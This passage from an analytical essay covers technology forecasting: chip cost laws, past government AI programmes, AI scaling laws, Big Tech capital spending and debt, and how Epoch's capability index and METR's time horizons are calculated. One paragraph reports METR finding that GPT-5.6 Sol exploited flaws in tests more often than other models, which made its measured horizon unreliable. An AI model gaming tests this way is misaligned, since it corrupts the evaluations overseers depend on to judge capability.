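
Lower costs may also increase production, since cheaper chips attract more buyers. A strong correlation between cost and production therefore does not show that experience lowered the cost. Lafond and colleagues set this problem aside. They also cite research in which costs fell exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially, and a study suggesting that experience lowers costs partly because it leads companies to expect more sales and therefore to invest in research. If so, Wright's law would itself depend partly on expectations. Mollick attributes the falling cost of memory chips to the scale of production at the time, not to accumulated experience.

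### The rising price of a straight line

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research effort behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. They estimated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. At a steady rate of doubling, each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. At that productivity, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would need around 36 years for a recent doubling that took the industry two years.

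The cost of a new factory also rose, from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995 in constant dollars, according to Schaller. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that work his engineers had once done fairly casually now took teams of people with doctorates. Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before.

We would expect companies that treat a trend as a target to add researchers like this whenever progress gets harder. But the market could also explain the increase, because each fall in price brought in new customers whose money paid for more research. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the regular trend depended on exponentially growing inputs. Claims of self-sustaining acceleration in AI depend heavily on whether AI research has similar diminishing returns.

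### When physics pushed back

For decades, smaller transistors switched faster and could run at lower voltage, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip without making it run hotter. By the early 2000s, lowering the voltage further made transistors leak too much current. Flamm describes the result as a "brick wall" of power and heat that microprocessors hit in 2003 and 2004. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, almost stopped rising after decades of growth. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Chipmakers began to put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them.

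The number of transistors on a chip kept growing. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, chips with 30 billion transistors still fitted Moore's 1975 forecast in 2017. The same companies had expected both transistor counts and chip speeds to keep rising and had invested in both, so a difference in belief probably doesn't explain why only speed stalled. Engineers still had ways to fit more transistors on a chip, but they had no affordable way to remove the extra heat from a much faster one.

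Shrinking transistors became harder as well. Few companies had built more of their strategy around Moore's law than Intel, but its next manufacturing process, planned for about 2016, reached volume production only in 2019. The international roadmap ended with its 2015 edition, and a successor with a broader scope replaced it. Some in the industry still expected Moore's law to hold. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared it dead, and within days Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, insisted that it was alive. Manufacturers still name each generation after a shrinking length in nanometres, though the name no longer corresponds to any particular dimension of the transistor.

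### Two AI programmes that fell short

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would use many processors to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Its engineers hoped the machines would understand speech, translate between languages and give expert advice. The government spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million.

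The researchers built working parallel computers, along with an operating system and a programming language for them, but did not produce the promised abilities. Few companies wanted the machines. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised hardware had lost most of its advantage. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

The forecast had a large effect abroad, because other governments feared that Japan would succeed. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Its planners worked backwards from these applications to the vision, speech and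 reasoning software they would need, and then to the chips to run it. They expected research at every level to mature on schedule.

The hardware improved, but machine intelligence fell behind schedule. DARPA's experimental vehicle could follow roads at a test site near Denver, though changes in light and shadow could cause it to make errors. The agency ended that part of the programme in the late 1980s. The initiative advanced speech recognition and parallel computing, and its managers gradually moved money from AI to fast computers.

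As with chips, shared belief in these cases led governments to pay and companies and universities to work on a common plan. The aims were also achievable. In 2005 a car built at Stanford University drove itself 132 miles through the Mojave Desert to win a DARPA race. By then chips held about a thousand times as many components as in the mid-1980s, and researchers had better sensors and learning algorithms, advances that $1 billion had not produced 20 years earlier.

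### The Lighthill report

Pessimism had shaped AI funding a decade earlier. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He argued that methods that worked on small demonstrations would fail on realistic problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program with ten choices at each step has 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and ten billion after ten.

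The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities until the Alvey programme revived it. Geoffrey Hinton, who completed his doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for California. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. In Britain, Lighthill's pessimism was at least partly self-fulfilling, since the cuts helped produce the weak results he had predicted.

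The pessimism may not have held back AI as a whole by much. American researchers still had far more money than British ones and ran into the same explosion of possibilities, although the comparison is not clean because DARPA also reduced its support for AI in the mid-1970s. AI also disappointed in the 1980s, despite faster computers and much larger budgets, which suggests that extra money in 1973 would not have produced the promised machines. The extra money might have kept more people working on neural networks, but nobody can say how much sooner those would have succeeded.

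SEMATECH and Strategic Computing are the closest comparison, because they overlapped in time and the Pentagon put about $100 million a year into each in their early years. SEMATECH's members already had a working manufacturing process and could sell the chips made with each improvement to it. DARPA's planners needed solutions to several open problems before the armed forces would have anything to use. In both programmes, separate organisations timed their work to a shared expectation and so did it at the same time, but only the chipmakers were at a stage where more effort still brought reliable returns. In 1983, DARPA's planners could estimate those returns for hardware by extending Moore's law, but they had no comparable record for machine vision or reasoning.

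## How expectations of AI progress turn into chips and models

Since 2020, AI developers have had the kind of record DARPA's planners lacked. That year, researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors shrank along a smooth curve as training compute grew. A company could extend the curve to estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it. Such an estimate helps justify a budget for the chips, power and staff needed to produce the model. If the model is good, investors are more willing to believe the next estimate.

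*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a similar chain. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may or may not raise productivity. Expected productivity then attracts more finance. The framework is purely conceptual. One of Herrera's main concerns is that the links can move at very different speeds. For example, investors can change their minds in an afternoon, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

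### Scaling laws as investment guides

Researchers call the regularity that OpenAI found a scaling law. The 2020 study measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text on average. If developers divided their compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the loss followed roughly

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. A thousand times as much lowers it by 29%. Each further reduction of 11% costs ten times as much compute as the one before, but a developer knows roughly what the money will buy.

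Developers can also check the forecast cheaply by training smaller models first. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. If a full training run costs $100 million, a run with a thousandth of the compute costs about $100,000. Developers therefore discover most of the technical surprises that would worry an investor while the project is still cheap to cancel.

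A scaling law forecasts the loss at a given amount of compute, not at a given date, so it resembles Wright's law more than Moore's. Believing it does not change the curve. But anyone who uses it to predict the models of 2028 must also make an assumption about how much companies will spend by then, which depends on what the companies believe. A forecast of AI progress can therefore become self-amplifying through its effect on spending.

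The forecast can fail in several ways. The curve holds only for a particular way of training, and in 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that the usual way was wasteful. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, outperformed a model four times as large that had used the same compute but less data. Lower loss also may not produce abilities that customers will pay for, and the equation does not include revenue. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* adds the historical objection that every exponential curve eventually flattens. That is a good reason to expect a limit, but it does not help an investor judge whether the next tenfold increase will pay off.

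Forecasters of AGI use scaling laws too. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws, trends in compute and capital investment among the inputs with predictive value. They regard investment as a set of informed bets by people with money at stake. But these inputs are not independent. If investors bought chips because of forecasts based on scaling laws, a forecaster who treats the purchases as further evidence counts the same belief twice.

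### From a forecast to a budget

Every quarter, listed companies report their capital spending, which is the money they put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald puts their 2024 spending at about $250 billion, and *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. AI explains most of the growth, though some of the money goes to other things.

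Companies can revise these budgets within a quarter, but they have also signed much longer contracts. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

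Some of these plans directly assume future progress. Meta told investors that Muse, its AI system, is currently very expensive to run. The company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to earn a profit from it once revenue has grown. If efficiency improves more slowly, the spending will be harder to defend, even if Muse has plenty of users.

Epoch AI expects even investors who believe in scaling to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, look at the returns and then decide whether to pay for more. Increasing the compute of a $10 billion cluster a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion, and the loss would be enormous if the returns disappointed. Epoch AI gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who sought as much as $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. One economic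 model finds that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI considers this result dubious.

### From money to computing power

The larger the project, the longer a developer has to wait for its chips. Epoch AI estimated the delays in an essay based on figures up to mid-2025:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
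| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The delay grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors who wait to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next go through these delays one after another. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at its recent rate of about 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer delays would postpone this to around 2035.

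Epoch AI also gives reasons why the slowdown could be smaller. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before its release, so they would not have to wait for sales. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and determined ones can build much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years. A developer can also devote more of its existing chips to training, which postpones the effect on new models by a year or two.

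Actual growth in computing power gives only weak support to the argument so far. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that total global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) counts only the chips sold each quarter. Their combined computing power grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If it keeps growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent chips make up most of the total. But the drop in sales growth came before Epoch AI's essay, and the pace has been steady since. The figures also cover the whole industry, while the essay is mainly about a single developer.

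Spending does not always produce computing power on schedule. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Oracle gave notice that events beyond its control had disrupted a data centre project in New Mexico, after delays in electricity supply. Experienced AI researchers are also scarce. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them pay packages worth more than $100 million, but hiring researchers from other laboratories does not increase the industry's total research staff.

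These delays help to establish the order of cause and effect. If a data centre takes two years to build, a model trained in 2026 depends on decisions from about 2024, and the model's results cannot have caused those decisions. The expectation e in the linear model g = a + b·e is therefore partly an expectation from earlier years. The delays would be more informative if expectations changed often, but people who were optimistic about AI in 2024 were mostly still optimistic in 2026.

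### From a model back to the forecast

Training the largest models takes months, and developers publish benchmark scores on the day of release. Revenue follows a little later. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Subhani, and Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Such figures show that customers want AI, but it takes years to learn whether the investment pays off. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and 40.

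Some of the revenue also comes from investors rather than from people who use AI. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion. If its share price rises in response, it can afford to invest more. The chips can still train a model, but the sales are not independent evidence of demand. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill data centres with Nvidia's systems. Google invests in Anthropic and is also one of its suppliers. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

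Circular financing strengthens the feedback from results to forecasts in both directions. When confidence is high, investment raises sales and sales raise confidence. If confidence falls, a supplier can lose a customer and the value of its investment in that customer at the same time.

### Rivalry between companies and states

Subhani describes the spending race as a game of chicken that nobody can quit. But in a game of chicken, a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve, whereas AI companies usually say they spend because their rivals will spend too.

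An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion if neither builds new data centres and $5 billion if both do. If only one builds, it earns $12 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each company then earns more by building, whether or not it expects its rival to build, so a change in expectations would not stop the race. Now suppose a company building alone earns only $8 billion, because suppliers will not expand for a single customer. Each company then builds only if it expects the other to build, so whichever expectation they share comes true. The original numbers become a game of chicken if the companies earn only $1 billion each when both build. A company that expects its rival to build should then hold back and take the $2 billion.

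Executives would defend their budgets in any of these games, so their public statements cannot show which one the companies are in. Holding back is at least possible, since Apple has spent far less on data centres than the big cloud companies and runs some of its AI on Google's chips. If more companies can rent computing capacity they have not built, falling behind does them less harm, and their decisions to build depend less on whether they expect rivals to build.

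Governments also act on what they expect of one another. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. In January 2025 Donald Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The next month the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories". Rivalry can also reduce investment, because export controls keep chipmakers from selling to willing customers.

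### The critics of AGI promises

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that make those promises easier to keep. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for this process in two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett argues that both men make prophecies despite saying they are not prophets. They present AGI as the next stage of history, acknowledge its risks without changing the story to account for them, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Readers who accept the essays' account may never consider developing AI more slowly or under someone else's control.

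OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so they had some reason to describe different futures, but the two essays are alike. Barkett infers that this is partly because the companies occupy the same position in the industry. That is plausible, but two essays are a small sample. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI can attract so much money because the goal is vague. Each investor can imagine a different market for it, and if one use disappoints, AGI's promoters can point to another. A drug such as insulin has a definite purpose, so failure is much harder to explain away. A vague promise suits venture capitalists because they look for companies that could grow enormously and do not require them to be profitable yet.

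However, the companies with the largest budgets hardly appeal to AGI when they address shareholders. Fitzgerald tracks mentions of superintelligence in their quarterly reporting and found none in October 2026 from Amazon or Google, which both talked about customers and capacity.

A stronger reply is that hype may pay for training, but a program still has to pass its tests, and a computer-checked mathematical proof is correct whatever investors think. Subscription renewals are also evidence, because businesses that renew have usually had a chance to find out whether the product works. But revenue is weaker evidence than solved problems, because companies can sell AI below cost. According to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Anthropic lost $42 billion in the previous year. At least part of what it paid its cloud suppliers must therefore have come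 from investors.

### Paying for the boom

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for data centres out of their own earnings. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX to this group, which now owns xAI and planned to spend up to $88 billion in 2026. Of the five companies, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

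The others have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX sold more than $200 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds in 2026 up to early August, according to Bloomberg data cited by 李 in *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*. Highly rated technology companies sold only about $13 billion in the same part of 2025. Almost all the new bonds fell below their issue price on the first day of trading. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that investors were cautious about AI companies' bonds in September but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms.

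This caution has cost the largest companies very little. According to 董, the extra interest that investors demand on their bonds rose by about a quarter of a percentage point during 2026. On $200 billion of debt, that adds $500 million a year, less than a thousandth of the four cloud companies' planned spending.

Smaller developers are closer to the point where borrowing is too expensive for a project to be worth building. If a project is expected to return 12% and borrowing costs nearly as much, there is no reason to build it. CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company that is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and agreed to pay 7.875% interest. All four of the riskier data centre bonds issued since July sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. At the time of the report, lenders had tightened terms but had not forced any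 major deal to be withdrawn.

### Changes in belief that capability did not cause

If expectations drive spending, then spending should fall when confidence falls, even if the technology is as good as before. Several episodes since 2025 come close to testing this.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off the company's value. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, not counting earlier research and experiments. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Eight days after the fall, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025, and in July it raised the figure to $85 billion. The four big cloud companies together spent about two thirds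 more in 2025 than in 2024.

This doesn't show that belief has no effect on spending. DeepSeek's results were real news about the technology, and they could justify buying either fewer chips or more, since cheaper AI needs fewer chips for each task but may attract many more users. The fall in share prices also reflected shareholders' opinions, while executives decided what to spend. In 2025 most of those executives had enough cash to ignore the stock market.

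The release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 is a clearer case of mood diverging from capability. Many users had expected a leap and were disappointed, and talk of an AI bubble grew, but METR estimated the model's time horizon at a little over two hours, in line with the recent trend. By October, Alphabet had raised its spending plan for the year again, to $91–93 billion. The people who set the budgets evidently did not share the disappointment, or at least it did not outweigh the orders they were receiving from customers.

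Something similar happened in the last week of July 2026, when large investors sold technology shares at an unprecedented pace, partly because profits were not keeping up with capital spending (Subhani 2026, *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*). By the end of that month, the four cloud companies had raised their combined capital spending plans for the year from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion. Shares had recovered by mid-August.

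The causes are harder to separate in the autumn. Alphabet's revenue had grown by 25%, but its shares dropped by as much as 13% after it reported its results on 28 October because it was spending more cash than it brought in. High spending damaged confidence here, so a simple comparison of share prices and budgets would get the causal order wrong. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that week that they would keep investing.

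*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% and Nvidia by 9.3% on 5 November. Two days earlier, American voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centres. The analyst Dan Ives expected at least 10% of planned AI data centres in the United States to be cancelled, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). He still expected technology companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, but thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. If he is right, the cancellations will not show how expectations of AI progress affect construction, because a ban stops construction however optimistic the builder is.

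By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% from their October peak. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) lists falling confidence, tighter credit, the elections, an investigation into Nvidia's accounting and the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a scandal. None of these involved AI becoming less capable. In the same week, Nvidia raised its forecast of 2027 revenue because demand for its chips was strong.

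Huang's unexpected return on 23 November is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose by 31.5% that day, their biggest gain in more than two decades, and fell by 5.9% early the next morning. His return did not change what AI models could do, but it may have changed how well investors expected Nvidia to be run. It also came too late to affect any published spending figures, and most of the chips due in early 2027 were probably already on order.

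A long fall in confidence would be more informative now than in 2025, because more of the industry depends on outside money. Microsoft can still pay for its data centres from its own cash, while companies such as CleanSpark must sell bonds to build theirs. If both kinds face the same demand and local rules, but only the companies that need to borrow cut back, the difference would be a rough measure of how much investors' beliefs matter.

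## What the measures of AI capability can and cannot show

Spending on AI is much easier to measure than the progress it produces. To find out whether AI improved faster this year than last year, we have to compare two gains made at different levels of ability, which requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as they do with temperature. Exam marks don't provide such a scale, because going from 80% to 90% may take far more learning than going from 40% to 50%.

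Most claims about the pace of AI rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or on METR's time horizon. Both use item response theory, a branch of statistics that testing organisations use to compare people who have answered different questions.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one can follow progress for long. The ECI therefore joins 41 of them into one scale, using this formula:

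probability of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how steeply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

For example, here are the expected scores of two invented models on two invented benchmarks:

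| | Easy benchmark (a = 1, b = 0) | Hard benchmark (a = 2, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (θ = 2) | 88% | 50% |

Model B is one unit more able than model A, which raises its score by 15 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. Epoch AI does the reverse, starting from the scores and finding the values of θ, a and b that fit them best. If a later model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, its ability must be 3, even if nobody tests it on the easy one. This is how the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

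The zero point and unit size of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged, so an ECI of 160 does not mean twice the ability of an ECI of 80.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

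Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own version, the AECI. According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, replaced abstract difficulty with the time that people need for a task. METR pays experienced engineers to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

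probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then one hour. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

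The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people roughly that long, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

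METR calculates error bars by repeating the analysis on random resamples of its tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

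The intervals are so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for these models. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above that length. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. Small decisions about the analysis also began to affect the results more. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, the horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

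GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR found that the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

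In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

### The same data on three scales

Suppose that four models, released a year apart, solve 3.6%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the tasks on a benchmark. Here are the same results on three scales:

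| Year | Tasks solved | Logarithm of the share solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | −3.33 | −3.30 |
| 2 | 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 25% | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.00 |

The scores in successive years are 3.6%, 10%, 25% and 50%. A chart of the raw scores shows acceleration, because the yearly gains are 6.4, 15 and 25 percentage points. A logarithmic chart of the same scores shows a slowdown, because they rise 2.8-fold, then 2.5-fold, then twofold. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) triple every year, so the log-odds rise in a straight line. If the odds triple twice more, the next scores will be 75% and 90%, and the raw chart will also show a slowdown.

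All three charts are correct. The log-odds chart is the closest to the ECI, but choosing it doesn't settle whether capability itself grew steadily.

AI researchers had a similar argument about "emergent" abilities. In 2022, a group mostly from Google reported that some skills, such as arithmetic with large numbers, appeared suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Researchers at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but someone who needs the whole answer still sees the model go from useless to fairly useful.

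Equal proportional increases in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a curve to the relationship between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI, instead of assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their curve was better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. However, when they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its time horizon, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. The flat part of the curve greatly affects comparisons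 between certain models but has much less effect on the overall trend.

### Lewis's case against the vertical axis

*General capability* (Lewis, August 2026) makes the most general version of this objection, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. A test score measures how well a model answers questions, which is only related to the ability we care about. A loose relationship is enough to conclude that the better scorer is probably more able, but we would need an almost exact one to tell how much more able. Fast runners, for example, tend to be better footballers, but running speed doesn't show how much better one footballer is than another.

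In the ECI, the function σ determines which gains count as equal, and the data provide little evidence on whether it is the right function. Lewis cites a test in which a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the benchmark scores as well as the logistic curve did. He concedes that the choice of function alone would not change the broad shape of the chart.

The choice matters more for time horizons. Lewis finds that each gain of six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in score become exponential growth in hours. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so the exponential curve may reflect how people work as much as how AI improves. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes in the data he uses) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier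 progress in AI, which Lewis considers absurd.

This is a good argument against reading "twice the horizon" as "twice as capable". The horizon is still meaningful, since completing longer tasks is useful in itself. But Lewis also points out that the commercial value of a longer horizon depends on how well companies can use it.

Stretching the axis can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't easily create a sharp bend. If the rate of progress suddenly doubles, it also doubles on any smoothly stretched axis, because the stretching multiplies the slopes just before and after the change by the same factor. The apparent acceleration in 2024 would therefore still appear on most other scales.

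Lewis suggests that the measurement scale itself may change partway along. Many benchmarks released since the start of 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. He calculates that these benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, meaning they separate models more sharply. METR's suite has a similar discontinuity between its very short tasks and its longer ones. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 independent steps 36% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like an acceleration once the test consists mainly of longer tasks.

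Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination. This fits Lewis's explanation, but he acknowledges that the evidence is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the newer benchmarks really did have higher discrimination, the statistical model correctly accounted for this, and AI progress had also sped up.

### Comparisons that need no exact scale

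Lewis's argument does not undermine rankings of models or measurements of the delay between them. If one model beats another on most benchmarks, it is probably better at the kind of work those benchmarks test, whatever the size of the gap. If one company reaches every level of capability six months after another, the delay is six months on any scale that keeps the levels in the same order.

The date on which a model first passes a fixed test is useful for the same reason, particularly if someone predicted it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low. METR's November figure of about a working week is well above 24 hours, although the tasks had changed. This is evidence that progress was faster than one well-informed person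 expected, but it is weaker evidence of acceleration, because the forecast could have been too low even if the trend had not changed.

Agreement between measures is more useful if they are likely to go wrong for different reasons. The ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024, but both may have shifted towards tasks that suit reasoning models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. Lewis prefers concrete indicators such as security incidents, and considers economic measures the least bad for AI in general. But economic measures respond slowly and depend on prices, regulation and how quickly companies adopt AI.

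### The dispute over METR's graph

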